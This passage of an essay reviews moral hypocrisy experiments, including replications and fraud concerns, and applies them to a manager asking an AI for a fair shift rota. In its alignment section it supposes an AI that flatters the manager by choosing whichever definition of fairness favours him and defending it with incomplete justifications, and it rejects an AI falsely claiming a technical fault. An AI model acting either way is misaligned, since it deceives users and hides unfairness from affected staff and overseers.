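No large, preregistered replication of Batson's coin-flip procedure seems to exist. FORRT's replication atlas lists a failed replication of a study called "Moral Hypocrisy", but that is Valdesolo and DeSteno's work on group labels, which did not involve cheating on a coin flip. A proper replication would not be very expensive. To estimate *h* to within 0.1, researchers would need about 320 flippers, or about 650 participants if half of them flip.

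Dong and colleagues had nearly that many in their preregistered third study, but they were studying feelings of moral superiority and changed the procedure for that purpose. Both tasks paid the same 80-cent bonus, and the good one was better only because it was shorter. The instructions, as the researchers describe them, also did not say that giving both people an equal chance was the fairest method. Defever's experiment is closer to the original because it used Batson's own materials, though a camera recorded the flips.

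| Experiment | What the participant did after losing | Share of losers who cheated (*h*) |
|---|---|---|
| Batson's group, without a mirror or shocks | Filled in a form assigning the tasks | About 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Defever, 161 students | The same | About 0.43 |
| Dong and colleagues, first and third studies | Reported how her own coin had landed | 0.37 and 0.39 |
| Dong and colleagues, second study | Started one of the tasks on the computer | 0.88 |
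| Lönnqvist and co-authors, 64 dictators | Divided the money | At least 0.74 |
| Lin and Miller, fourth study | Assigned the tasks | About 0.5 of those who kept up the appearance of following the randomiser |

The 0.88 needs explaining. The researchers had set the computerised randomiser to give everyone the long task, so all of the 88% who then did the short one had cheated. (If the randomiser had been fair, the same percentage would have meant an *h* of only 0.76.)

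Every team found cheating, which is the most important point in Batson's favour. But the rates differ too much for chance to be a likely explanation. If the true share of coin-flippers who took the positive task in Kansas had been 70%, as it was for Defever, 34 or more of the 38 flippers would have taken it only about once in 230 experiments. Either Defever's students were more honest, or his camera made them more honest, or the Kansas results somewhat overstate the cheating. Nobody can tell which without repeating the experiment.

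In these online studies, people who said that being moral was central to who they were cheated less on the computer, where somebody might have kept a record, but cheated as much as anyone else with their own coins. This supports Batson's interpretation as well as his numbers. Dong and colleagues suggest that calling oneself moral partly reflects a concern with how one looks to others. The finding is modest, since it compares a significant result in one study with non-significant results in two others, but it comes from a group with no stake in the original experiments.

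### How many people lie when nobody can check?

Economists and psychologists have run hundreds of experiments in which participants toss a coin or roll a die in private and are paid according to what they report. Unlike in Batson's experiment, everyone has to toss or roll, the money comes from the researchers, and participants who lose can get the reward only by lying about the result.

Gerlach and colleagues compared four such tasks by measuring how far people's reports exceeded the honest average. The measure is (*m* − *t*)/(*t*max − *t*), where *m* is the average report, *t* is the average that honest people would give and *t*max is the highest possible report. For a fair coin, *t* is 50% and *t*max is 100%, which gives the same formula we used to calculate *h* for Batson's flippers.

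| Task | What a lie consists of | Dishonest share of the possible gain | Estimated share who lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender–receiver game | Telling another participant that the worse option pays her more | 51% | 51% |
| Coin flip | Reporting a win after a loss | 31% | About 30% |
| Die roll | Reporting a higher number | 30% | At most 52% |
| Number puzzles | Claiming puzzles one hasn't solved | 17% | 48% |

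In the coin-flip tasks, participants reported winning 66% of the time. The 30% lying rate applies only to those who lost, so about 15% of everyone who tossed a coin lied. Corrections for unpublished studies would lower the estimate further. Individual experiments across the four tasks ranged from complete honesty to everyone claiming the maximum, so there is probably no natural rate of lying.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, drew on 90 studies and concluded that people lie surprisingly little. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. More than a quarter of people may still lie, because many people who roll a die lie by less than the maximum. The two meta-analyses also share many experiments, so this one doesn't fully independently confirm the other.

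So Batson's losers, 80% of whom cheated, behaved very differently from most people who toss a coin in private. Believing they had a real opponent doesn't explain the difference, because people should, if anything, be more reluctant to cheat another participant than a research budget. Being students doesn't explain it either, because students took part in about 77% of the experiments in the meta-analysis.

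A better explanation is that Batson's participants were allowed to take the positive task anyway. Lin and Miller found that people think this freedom makes it more acceptable to ignore the coin. Someone who lies to a researcher about a coin toss for money gets money she wasn't entitled to, whereas Batson's participants gained only the appearance of fairness by being dishonest.

Cheating in Batson's task may also require a less explicit lie. In a private-report task, the participant states that the coin landed on the winning side, whereas in Batson's she only writes down who will do which task. Dong's studies fit this explanation fairly well, because *h* was below 0.4 when people had to report a coin's result and 0.88 when they only had to start the task they preferred. Defever's result doesn't fit, since his students used Batson's form and still cheated much less than Batson's students did.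 A simple experiment could test the idea by having half of the flippers write down how the coin landed before they assign the tasks.

The people who choose to flip may also be unusual. Batson's *h* is higher than the one in private-report tasks, where everybody has to toss, which suggests that the coin also attracts people who want an excuse for taking the better task. If it attracted only fairer people, *h* would probably be lower, since those who don't care about fairness can take the task openly. Few of Lönnqvist's dictators chose a coin they couldn't fudge, which supports the same interpretation.

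The two literatures are closer than they look when their results are expressed as shares of all participants. About 20% of the women in Batson's coin experiment probably lost the flip and took the positive task anyway, compared with the 15% or so who lie about a coin in the meta-analysis. The big difference is that 45% of Batson's participants took the positive task openly. It would be wrong to cite his experiment as evidence that four people in five are liars, or the meta-analyses as evidence that most people will treat a stranger fairly.

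The larger literature supports the idea that people care about appearances. Gerlach and colleagues found that about as many people lie about puzzles as about dice, but those who lie about dice claim much more. A six is as likely as any other number, so reporting one doesn't look suspicious, whereas a perfect puzzle score would, because in 91% of the puzzle experiments nobody honestly solved every puzzle. Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments to compare explanations of why people tell the truth, and concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. Batson would call the wish to be honest integrity, and these experiments provide stronger evidence for it than his do.

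### Did anyone owe the stranger a coin toss?

Better statistics would not answer Sie's objection, which is that Batson's participants may have done nothing wrong by taking the good task.

When two people helping with spilled groceries spot a bracelet at the same moment, it seems fair to give them an equal chance at it because neither can plausibly deny the other's equal claim. If a large carton of cereal blocks one person's view, the other can pick up the bracelet and exclaim at her luck, and most of us wouldn't think she had cheated anyone. It would be more awkward if the person behind the cereal were her best friend, because friends are supposed to share their good fortune. Similarly, it is much harder to grab the last parking space or restaurant table after someone else who wants it has caught your eye.

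In Batson's experiment, the researchers let the participant decide who gets which task. She never sees the other person, who will never learn that she had a choice. She therefore seems to be in the position of the person who got to the bracelet first and had the stronger claim to it. But an experimenter has just told her what earlier participants considered fairest, and it would be odd to mention fairness if the two people did not have equal claims. Sie thinks this statement may persuade people to endorse a rule that they wouldn't follow in ordinary life and shouldn't have to.

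Participants could then be wrong that the equal-chance rule applies at all, or right that following it is best but wrong to treat it as a requirement. When asked about morality, people often describe an ideal world. Sie cites research in which people predicted their own behaviour better when asked separately what they would ideally do and what they would really do. She also doubts that the people who faced a mirror without a stated rule were inventing a standard to suit themselves. Perhaps focusing on themselves helped them see more honestly that they owed the stranger nothing.

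Participants themselves named a random method as the most moral one. Batson took the rule from what people in earlier runs had said. Most of the people who cheated in Defever's study still endorsed a fair method, or giving the task away, afterwards, even though it would have been more comfortable to disown the rule.

That reply is weaker than it looks. Defever's students had all read the experimenter's rule beforehand, and few of the people who faced Batson's mirror without reading it named a random method. The rule may therefore have prompted many of the students' answers, but too few people answered in front of the mirror to be sure.

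The online studies are more helpful. Dong and colleagues apparently told nobody that an equal chance was fairest, yet between 40% and 46% of participants chose to toss a coin when they had to find a coin themselves. People evidently don't need to be told that a coin toss is fair to see its appeal, though listing it as an option may hint that they ought to use it.

We can extend the bracelet example to people who flip the coin and cheat. Suppose the woman who was first to reach the bracelet offers to toss for it, tosses the coin behind the cereal carton, loses, and announces that she has won. She couldn't defend herself by saying that she never owed anyone a toss. Batson's case is milder, because the stranger never heard an offer and so had nothing to rely on. Still, the participant lets the experimenter believe that chance gave her the task, and perhaps lets herself believe it too.

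Sie's objection may therefore clear the openly selfish participants, nearly half the total, but not the cheats. It does make their cheating a small dishonesty about fairness rather than a serious wrong to the stranger. She concludes that people care so much about moral labels that a principle can influence them even if they wouldn't accept it on reflection, which is compatible with a good deal of hypocrisy.

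### Choosing not to know

Some of the best independent support for Batson comes from a dictator game that involved no coin and no lie. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), one person, the dictator, chose either $6 for herself and $1 for another person, or $5 for each. Of the 19 dictators who saw all the payments, 14 (74%) chose the equal split.

Other dictators saw only that one option would pay them $6 and the other $5. The recipient's payments might be the same as before, or they might be swapped, so that the $6 option was also better for the recipient. Dictators could find out by clicking a button, which cost nothing. Of 32 dictators, 14 didn't click. Among the 16 who faced the original payments, only six (38%) chose the equal split.

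Anyone who wanted the recipient to do well had every reason to click, but not clicking appealed to people who wanted $6 without having to feel or look greedy. They could use this wiggle room without misreporting a result or breaking a rule they had chosen.

The original comparison was small, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. Larson and Capra (2009), in a paper also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment and confirmed the result. They used controls for other explanations and a double-blind procedure, so even the experimenters couldn't connect a choice with the person who made it. Dictators who only wanted to impress the experimenters should then have had no reason to stay ignorant, so the replication suggests that some people avoid information to protect their self-image.

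Later research found a smaller effect. Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) combined the decisions of 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. About 40% avoided the information, much as in the original, but the option to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by only 15.6 percentage points, less than half of the original drop. Some of the ignorance may also be due to inertia, since Zachary Grossman (2014) found that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose ignorance.

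The finding is more robust than the mirror results, but it supports only part of Batson's claim. People who don't click avoid learning whether they are being unfair, whereas Batson's cheats assign themselves the better task after learning that the coin favoured the stranger.

*Children Develop a Veil of Fairness* (2014), by Alex Shaw and colleagues, examined how children's concern with seeming fair develops. In the first two experiments, most children aged six to eight divided things fairly when the experimenter knew what they were doing, but fewer did when they could be unfair and still look fair to her. The third experiment resembled Batson's. Children aged six to eleven assigned a good and a bad prize to themselves and another child, either by deciding outright or by flipping a coin in private. Older children flipped much more often than younger ones but were just as likely to get the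 good prize, because they reported winning more often than would be expected from a fair coin.

At face value, this is striking support for Batson, since it suggests that children learn to use the fair procedure before they learn to accept its result. However, one of Shaw's five co-authors was Francesca Gino, which complicates that reading.

### Fraud, and what is still safe to cite

In 2021, three researchers who write the blog *Data Colada* presented evidence that someone had fabricated data in a well-known 2012 paper, which claimed that people are more honest if they sign a declaration at the top of a form rather than the bottom. The suspect data came through co-author Dan Ariely, and the journal retracted the paper. In 2023 the bloggers alleged tampering in another experiment from that paper and in three other papers, all four co-written by Francesca Gino, then a Harvard professor. More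 retractions followed, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. Ariely and Gino both deny falsifying data.

Shaw's study of children is not among those four papers. But a reader can't tell from a published article who collected the data or whether anyone else saw them, and Gino's co-authors have tried to supply this information. For example, Many Co-Authors' *Living #20* has a table for a 2020 paper on politically incorrect language that records, for each study, whether Gino was involved in collecting the data and whether her co-authors have the raw files. Until somebody repeats the experiment with children, it is fair to mention it as a suggestive result, with Gino's name attached, but not to rest an argument on it.

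Similar caution applies to Ariely's puzzle experiments. Other laboratories have used the same puzzles, so the claim that many people cheat a little no longer depends on him. But correcting for publication bias sharply reduces the estimated amount of cheating on these puzzles, and a registered replication of the best-known experiment in the series, on the Ten Commandments, did not reproduce its result.

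Selective publication is probably a larger problem than fraud. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) analyzed 286 statistical tests from 99 of the articles in the meta-analysis by Gerlach's team. He used a z-curve, which uses the strength of published results to estimate how many weaker ones are missing. About 69% of the published tests were statistically significant, but he estimates that only about 8% of all the tests researchers ran would have been. He also estimates that about 38% of the significant results would replicate if other researchers repeated the tests exactly (95% confidence interval: 26% to 49%). In 11 of the 61 articles with more than one test, the results were suspiciously uniform.

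Bartoš coded all the tests himself, which could have introduced bias, so he replaced some of them with simulated results from well-designed studies. Even replacing a quarter made no meaningful difference. However, all the articles date from before 2019, and newer work may be better.

These problems affect some claims much more than others. Bartoš examined tests of hypotheses, such as whether a reminder or a promise reduces lying. Researchers who find no effect may never publish, so the published effects are too large or not real. A meta-analysis can have the same bias. Gerlach and colleagues describe the evidence that ethical reminders reduce dishonesty as seemingly unambiguous, although the large replication of the commandments experiment had already found no such reduction. Estimates of how many people lie are less vulnerable, because an experiment can measure this whether or not it confirms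 a hypothesis.

Batson's experiments are not in that sample, and nobody appears to have questioned the integrity of his data, but the same distinction applies to them. Several independent teams, using different tasks, payoffs and populations, have found that a substantial share of people who lose a private flip take the better option anyway, so that result is well established. The 80% figure is an estimate for Batson's procedure and his students. The rate for people in general could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%, depending on how the choice is set up. His claims about what changes the rate, including the mirror and imagining the other person's feelings, come from the kind of small hypothesis test that most often fails when repeated.

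## What do the experiments predict about someone who tells an AI to be ethical?

A manager runs a warehouse team of ten people, including himself. Each week five work days and five work nights, and everybody prefers days. The manager types "Allot next week's shifts fairly" into an AI system and posts the rota it produces. If the system draws names at random, he should work days half the time, so he is in much the same position as a participant given a coin to flip.

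Nobody has run a moral hypocrisy experiment on people who tell an AI to be ethical. Batson's participants divided dull tasks and raffle tickets, so anything their behaviour suggests about the manager is inference, including the predictions and the arithmetic about his rota. Only the arguments credited to named authors come from published work.

An INSEAD Knowledge article has already applied the coin toss to the workplace, though without an AI. In its example, a boss privately lets a salesperson choose between two accounts with the same commission, one of which comes with an unpleasant client. If the boss offers to toss a coin, many people will probably accept, because they don't want to be obviously selfish. If they lose, many will take the nicer client anyway.

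### From the coin to the rota

| In the experiment | On the rota | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the coin | Asking the system to be fair | A typed sentence costs even less than a coin toss |
| Tossing again | Rerunning the system until it gives him days | The software may keep a record |
| Ignoring the result | Quietly editing the rota before posting it | His colleagues know who made the rota |
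| Deciding afterwards what heads meant | Leaving "fair" undefined until he has seen the result | People are often vague for innocent reasons |
| A labelled coin | A precise rule, such as "draw five names at random and post the first draw" | Software can enforce a rule as well as state it |
| A mirror | A report that sets his own shifts beside the rule | A mirror shows him his face, while a report shows him the discrepancy |
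| Letting the experimenter flip | A system that posts the rota before he can change it | He may be able to switch to another system |

Leaving "fair" undefined gives the manager more room to favor himself than it may seem to. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) shows that even a value nearly everyone endorses, such as truthfulness, hides conflicting definitions. Fairness on a rota could mean a random draw, strict alternation, priority for people with long journeys, or priority for those who covered for a sick colleague last month. Suppose each of these four readings has an independent 50% chance of giving the manager days in a given week. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. If he chooses a reading after seeing what each would give him, he can do slightly better than Batson's coin flippers without rerunning anything or lying.

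The manager may also have a good reason to work days, such as suppliers who visit only in the morning. Sie argued that people owe each other an equal chance only when their claims are equal, so a manager who openly reserves the day shift for himself because of the suppliers may be doing nothing wrong. But he could have put that reason into the rule before the draw. If he thinks of the suppliers only in weeks when he draws nights, the reason looks more like an excuse.

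### Seven predictions

The predictions concern managers who can see the result before anyone else and change it without much risk.

1. Many managers will ask for fairness. Half of the participants in the original coin study by Batson et al. flipped, and more did when the other person would know who had assigned the tasks. A rota has the manager's name on it, and asking is even easier than tossing a coin, so well over half should do it. If only a small minority of managers asked for fairness when the system offered it, the comparison with the coin would fail at the first step.

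2. Asking will raise their opinion of themselves, even when they then ignore the result. The cheats whom Batson, Thompson and Chen caught rated themselves above people who openly took the better task and below fair participants. Managers who ask for a fair rota and then edit it should fall in between too, though their ratings could also be insincere.

3. The results will still lean their way. If managers reject a losing draw as often as people in the coin experiments did (about 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the procedure), those who ask for fairness will work days between 70% and 95% of the time. The staff may be hardly better off than if nobody had mentioned fairness, just as Batson's appeal to fairness did little for the stranger.

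4. Managers who most want to seem moral will ask most often, but won't be much fairer afterwards. Batson's group found this pattern among participants who described themselves as morally responsible, though the evidence about their honesty after the flip is much weaker than the evidence about flipping.

5. Precise wording alone won't be enough. Most people who flipped Batson's labelled coin still took the positive task, and stressing fairness on the form brought no clear improvement in honesty. A precise rule does make some excuses harder. A manager who has written "post the first draw" can't easily decide later that fairness meant something else, so he should rely less on redefinition and more on reruns and edits. Researchers who counted only changes of definition might conclude, wrongly, that the rule had worked.

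6. A report that only the manager sees will have little effect, and it may do harm if he hasn't fixed a rule first. Defever could not reproduce the effect of Batson's mirror, and without a stated rule some people in front of the mirror called it moral to take the better task. A manager who reads "You worked days in ten of the last twelve weeks" might likewise conclude that managers ought to work days. This is the least certain of the seven predictions, since a report of that kind points out the discrepancy much more directly than a mirror does.

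7. Showing him the rota from the position of somebody who is worse off will help more than another line about fairness. Participants who started with an advantage gave it up far more often after imagining themselves in the other person's place. The system could ask the manager to picture being the colleague who has just worked four weeks of nights. One experiment is thin support, and Batson (2008), in *Moral masquerades*, describes the effects of this kind of exercise as limited.

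We would expect the third prediction from self-interest alone, since most people would guess that managers tend to get good shifts. The first, second and fifth predictions test Batson's account better. If he is right, managers who intend to keep the day shift should still take the trouble to ask for a fair rota, think better of themselves for having asked, and keep the shift even after stating the rule exactly.

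### Would he accept a rota he cannot change?

Suppose the software has a lock. If the manager turns it on before the draw, the system posts the first rota straight to the wall and he can't edit it. Lin and Miller's account and the one Lönnqvist and his co-authors defend make opposite predictions about whether he'll turn it on.

If Lin and Miller are right, he sincerely hopes to win the day shift by luck and hasn't thought much about losing. He should be fairly willing to turn on the lock, as most of their participants were willing to use a binding randomiser. The lock then holds him to a draw he really wanted, even if on Friday afternoon he would otherwise have told himself that he never had to ask for one. The timing matters because once he has seen that he drew nights, the same lock only stops him from doing what he now wants.

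If Lönnqvist and his co-authors are right, he wants to appear to accept a draw while keeping a way out of the result, so he'll leave the lock off. He may not say why, and could instead complain that the system is inflexible or doesn't understand the business. Some of these complaints would be true.

An optional lock could help the staff substantially or hardly at all, depending on how many managers accept it. If 62 out of 100 accept, as in Lin and Miller's study, about 31 of them will draw days. On the pessimistic assumption that everyone who refuses the lock ends up on days, the other 38 bring the total to 69. If only 12 or 13 accept, as the figures from Lönnqvist's dictators would suggest, the total on the same assumption is about 94. A fair draw for everybody would put 50 managers on days.

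Both accounts may be right, but about different weeks. *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* discusses experiments in which the threat of electric shocks made most coin users want to flip the coin themselves. Similarly, a manager might accept the lock for an ordinary week in March and refuse it for the week of Christmas. A company that tried the lock in a quiet month could therefore badly overestimate its popularity.

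A lock also has to allow for emergencies. If the manager's child falls ill on Sunday night, holding him to the draw would be cruel, and most of his staff would agree. But he could use any exception as an excuse. He can reduce this risk by naming the exceptions in advance and letting someone else decide when they apply. A manager who sincerely wants a fair rota has little reason to object to that, except the extra work.

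### What does he want?

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Paul Christiano, 2018) gives the best-known definition of intent alignment. Christiano means it *de dicto*, so a system is aligned if it tries to do whatever the person wants, even if it is mistaken about what that is. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if she was trying to buy what he wanted. Christiano adds that "what H wants", where H is the human operator, is even more problematic than "trying", and that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem.

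*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things a system might align with, including a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, and the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed. These roughly agree for most requests, but they can conflict when a manager asks for a fair rota and also wants to work days.

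The first possibility is that the system follows the stated instruction. It draws five names at random, or asks which kind of fairness he means, and reports the result. If he then types "run it again", a system that always obeys the latest instruction will repeat the draw, and will constrain him no more than the coin constrained Batson's participants. For the request for fairness to constrain him, the system has to give the earlier instruction some authority over the later one.

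Alternatively, the system may serve the wish shown in his behaviour. Over several months he has accepted every rota on which he works days and rerun nearly every rota on which he works nights. Gabriel, following Ng and Russell, points out that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The manager might dislike nights and care nothing about fairness. He might care about fairness but have a sick parent to look after in the evenings. Or he might want both the day shift and a rota that looks fair.

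The manager's repeated requests for fairness are evidence against pure indifference, because an indifferent manager could just assign himself the day shifts. If the record contains no sign of a sick parent, the last explanation fits best. Suppose the system is capable, and its training or its memory of past exchanges pushes it towards rotas the manager accepts without complaint. It can compare several definitions of fairness, find one that gives him days this week, and defend it in a reasonable paragraph that may be true but incomplete. Next week it can do the same with another definition.

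At that point the system supplies the wiggle room. A coin comes up against the manager half the time, and he then has to ignore it, toss it again or accept the loss. With this system he never sees a losing draw, so nothing would prompt him to compare his behavior with his own standards, which Batson thinks people avoid doing. A manager who sincerely meant to accept a loss would never find out whether he could. Someone who inspected the software for reruns and edits would find none, even though the manager worked the day shift every week.

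In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) make a similar argument about whole societies. They say that training on human approval produces sycophancy because people reward agreement more reliably than correction. Where nepotism is common, they expect a system aligned with local preferences to justify favouritism fluently and authoritatively. Applying this to one manager and a rota is an inference, but a small one.

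The last possibility is that the system serves what he would endorse on reflection. Gabriel notes that on Hume's view, someone can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any goal, including an unethical one. So a calm and well-informed manager might still endorse his unfair behavior, depending on what kind of person he is.

| The manager | His stated instruction | The wish his behaviour shows | What he might endorse on reflection |
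|---|---|---|---|
| Means to accept any result | A fair draw | A fair draw | A fair draw |
| Hopes to win honestly, then finds an excuse | A fair draw | Days, with an excuse when he loses | A draw he can't undo |
| Knowingly wants only to look fair | A fair draw | Days, on a rota that looks fair | Quite possibly the same thing |
| Avoids noticing that he is unfair | A fair draw | Days, and no reminder of the rule | A fair draw, or an open claim to the day shift |

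Reflection helps most in the second and fourth cases and least in the third, where the person already knows what he is doing. Even in the fourth case, it could backfire if the system invited the manager to reflect after he had drawn nights, when he would be most tempted to revise his standard to suit his conduct, as people sometimes do. The system would do better to ask before the draw, and to ask how he would judge another manager who reran the rota, since judging the two cases side by side seems to weaken the double standard.

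### How might a defender of intent alignment reply?

One reply is that intent alignment was never meant to guarantee ethical results. Christiano says he is concerned with getting a system to *try* to do the right thing, and that working out what is right is a separate problem. On this view, a system that helps a hypocrite seem fair has done its job, just as a locksmith has done his if the lock works, whoever owns the house. Employment law, trade unions and the other nine people on the team can deal with the manager's behavior.

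I think this is correct as a point about definitions, but it means that intent alignment is not a reason to expect ethical behaviour from systems whose owners ask for it. The argument also depends on staff and those enforcing the law being able to see what happened, which is harder when the system has written a plausible reason for every rota.

This reply leaves out part of Christiano's definition. An aligned system also tries to do what the person wants when it clarifies his wishes, so it could ask, "Do you want a new draw whenever you get nights?" The question would prompt him to compare his conduct with his rule, and I suspect that many managers would answer no and leave the rota alone. But Christiano also says that the system should weigh how annoying a question would be, and this one would annoy a hypocrite more than most. A system that respected his wishes about being questioned would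 therefore learn not to ask.

Another reply is that a principal's wishes aren't enough and need limits. Gabriel observes that a system can combine a person's direction with fixed constraints, as in Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they like unless they harm somebody else. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that there clearly have to be limits on what users can get a system to do to other people. These limits should protect people like the nine colleagues.

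Kazeev and Phan propose treating honesty as a constraint that a system may not trade for approval or success, and they count strategically incomplete answers as dishonest. Such a system could still give the manager day shifts every week if he asked for them, but it could not call the rota a fair draw, or describe the one definition of fairness that favours him and omit the three that don't. Judging from the experiments in which people could no longer pretend to be fair, some managers would then accept a real draw and others would claim the day shift openly. The second group would be no fairer than before, but their staff could see the unfairness and object to it.

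The same constraint prevents the opposite mistake. A system that cared only about fair outcomes might falsely tell the manager that a technical fault made reruns impossible. Kazeev and Phan rule this out because it is still deception, even if the purpose is good.

People may not buy an honest system. Kazeev and Phan concede that users will discard an assistant that scolds them, and they recommend a standard of integrity somewhat above that of the surrounding society rather than an absolute one. The behavioral scientist Nils Köbis says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* that competition can favour systems that comply with questionable requests. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that people openly disagree about how strict a system's limits should be. A manager who wants to avoid a strict system could therefore present his objection as a respectable opinion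 about AI policy, and the objection might be correct.

A more hopeful reply is that the instruction shows what the manager cares about and his reruns are only weakness. May would have some sympathy with this, since he doubts that people would bother with the coin if they didn't care about the rule. Kazeev and Phan similarly want AI to serve people's aspirations rather than the preferences their behavior reveals. But if a manager knowingly wants only to look fair, the instruction isn't an aspiration, and the system can't reliably tell him apart from managers who do want to be fair.

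A better reason for the system to follow the stated instruction is that other people are relying on the rule the manager announced, whatever he feels. He has told nine people that the rota is fair, and they will plan their weeks around it. A promise binds even someone who made it insincerely, and the same seems true of his announcement. On this view, the system is no longer purely intent-aligned, because what the staff are owed now limits what it will do for the manager.

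### Where a rota differs from a coin

Batson's group needed hidden observers to find out who had cheated, but software can log each rerun. Suppose the manager draws nights in six of twelve weeks and reruns the system in five of those six. If his reruns had nothing to do with the result, all five would fall in weeks when he drew nights only about once in 132 cases.

However, Zoe Rahwan, who worked with Köbis, points out in the same Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview that a log of someone typing "maximize my profit" doesn't show whether he meant it innocently. Repeated reruns are stronger evidence than a single prompt, but they could still have an innocent reason, such as a sick parent. A log is also useful only if someone reads it. In the bargaining games that Lonnqvist and colleagues ran, even a coin flip that nobody could verify protected players from punishment, so the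 staff may let a doubtful rota pass without checking it.

Unlike a coin, an AI system can also refuse. If it declined a sixth rerun, the manager would have to stop, argue, or make the rota by hand, all of which are more conspicuous than clicking a button. But staff who know that the system sometimes refuses may put more trust in the rotas it approves, so a manager who finds a wording that gets past the refusal can hide his self-interest better than he could with a coin.

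Batson's participants chose once and left, while a manager makes a rota every week. If he rejects 80% of losing draws, he will work days in about 11 weeks out of 12. A fair draw would give anyone 11 or more only about once in 315 twelve-week periods, so his staff could become suspicious just by checking a calendar. Cheating is much harder to detect when the burden is rare. If one person in ten has to work on Christmas Day, an honest manager has a 28% chance of avoiding it for twelve years in a row, compared with 78% for one who rejects 80% of losing draws. Hardly anyone works in a warehouse long enough to notice the difference.

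The idea that people hope to win honestly is also less plausible when the draw is repeated. A manager who understands a fair draw can hope to win it once, but not every week for a year, so one who keeps asking for draws should either come to accept his nights or realise that he doesn't intend to. If managers still asked for random draws after several months, still rejected their losses and still refused the lock, that would favour Lönnqvist's account over Lin and Miller's. Strict alternation offers a related test. It is easy to check and gives everyone the same number of nights, but it leaves nothing to chance, so it should appeal more to a manager who wants fairness than to one who wants a chance to win.

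Finally, the participant in the coin experiment was alone, but an AI system at work usually has several principals. The staff may be able to give it instructions, and the company may set rules that the manager can't change. Gabriel discusses these targets mainly for cases where one person directs one system, so his list doesn't settle whose wishes should count here. If all ten people chose the rule before any of them saw a draw, the manager would lose most of his freedom to decide what "fair" meant. Telling everyone how often managers end up on the day shift might also help, as similar information did in the earlier version of Lönnqvist's paper.

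Having more people give the instructions doesn't guarantee more integrity, because a company also likes to look ethical. INSEAD Knowledge gives the example of a firm that starts recycling but never makes itself accountable for continuing, and stops when costs go up. Similarly, if a firm buys scheduling software advertised as fair but chooses the version that lets managers edit rotas without leaving a record, staff have some reason to doubt that the firm wanted fairness.

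## Do people who hand decisions to AI behave as predicted?

A manager who has software draw up his rota is delegating part of a decision. Economists were studying how delegation affects fairness long before people could delegate to chatbots. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had people repeatedly either divide money with a recipient themselves or hire an agent to divide it. In three experiments, recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and often close to nothing.

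The principals could have kept just as much without an agent, so greed alone doesn't explain the difference. Something restrained them when they divided the money themselves but not when an agent did it. It may have been guilt, since a principal who hires a stingy agent never has to name the selfish division herself. It may also have been fear of blame, since Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) found that people who delegated an unfair choice were punished less for it.

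An AI can give people the same excuse only if they think it can be partly responsible. Getting $10 from a cash machine, for example, doesn't make people feel better about keeping it, because they don't see the machine as responsible.

### A dictator game with ChatGPT

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), Tontrup and Sprigman gave people $10 to divide with a recipient and let them involve ChatGPT in the decision. If they did, ChatGPT carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for payment. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment much longer, but about 35% did so anyway. In a control version, an ordinary computer program followed the same steps in place of ChatGPT. This helps separate the effect of involving something that seems like an agent from the effect of putting any machine between two people.

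People who involved ChatGPT gave significantly less to the recipient. Those who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that people use an AI to offload responsibility for a selfish choice, but people may instead have decided to involve it first and then called it responsible to feel better about the decision.

Prosocial people, who would normally give more, involved the AI more often than people who mostly look after themselves. This resembles Batson's finding that people who scored higher on an index of personal responsibility flipped the coin more often but were no fairer afterwards. In both cases, the people with the most reason to feel bad about selfishness most often used something that could make it easier to bear. The new evidence is better in one respect because involving ChatGPT took time.

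But a chatbot offers a different kind of relief from a coin flip, which looks fair. Having ChatGPT pass on a payment code is more like asking a colleague to deliver bad news, and it doesn't make a small transfer look any fairer.

The participants also chose whether to involve the AI, so we can't tell whether it made them less generous. Suppose 35 of 100 people would have given $2 with or without the AI, and the other 65 would have given $4. If the 35 involved ChatGPT because they felt uneasy about giving so little, its users would give half as much as everyone else, even though it hadn't changed how much anyone gave.

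The result for prosocial people makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. If prosocial people normally give more and were overrepresented among the users, the users should have been more generous than average. But the prosocial people who turned to ChatGPT may have been the less generous ones, or those who wanted to keep more than usual that day.

It would be safer to compare everyone offered ChatGPT with everyone offered only the ordinary program, whether or not they used it, because people would receive their offers at random. The difference would be hard to detect. If ChatGPT made each of its users give $1 less, the average for everyone offered it would fall by only 35 cents. If transfers have a standard deviation of about $2.50, researchers would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

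### Delegating a choice between two charities

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning whether each participant could delegate to another participant or to an AI. Its two experiments had 5,639 participants. Each could choose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net that would protect one child and a $7 donation for vitamin supplements for seven children, or let the delegate choose. The researchers would make the donation for one participant in ten. Anyone who delegated would never learn which charity got the money.

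In the first experiment, whose 800 participants were mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the other person. In the second, with representative samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.32% to the other person. This is surprising because surveys usually find that people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. They seem to dislike it less when the alternative is deciding themselves.

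The reasons people gave in the first experiment help to explain the gap. About 400 people were offered each kind of delegate, so the percentages correspond to 68 people who chose the AI and 27 who chose the human. Similar numbers in each group said they wanted to hand over responsibility (13 and 12). The big difference was in how many expected a better decision: 30 of those who chose the AI gave this reason, but only one of those who chose the human did.

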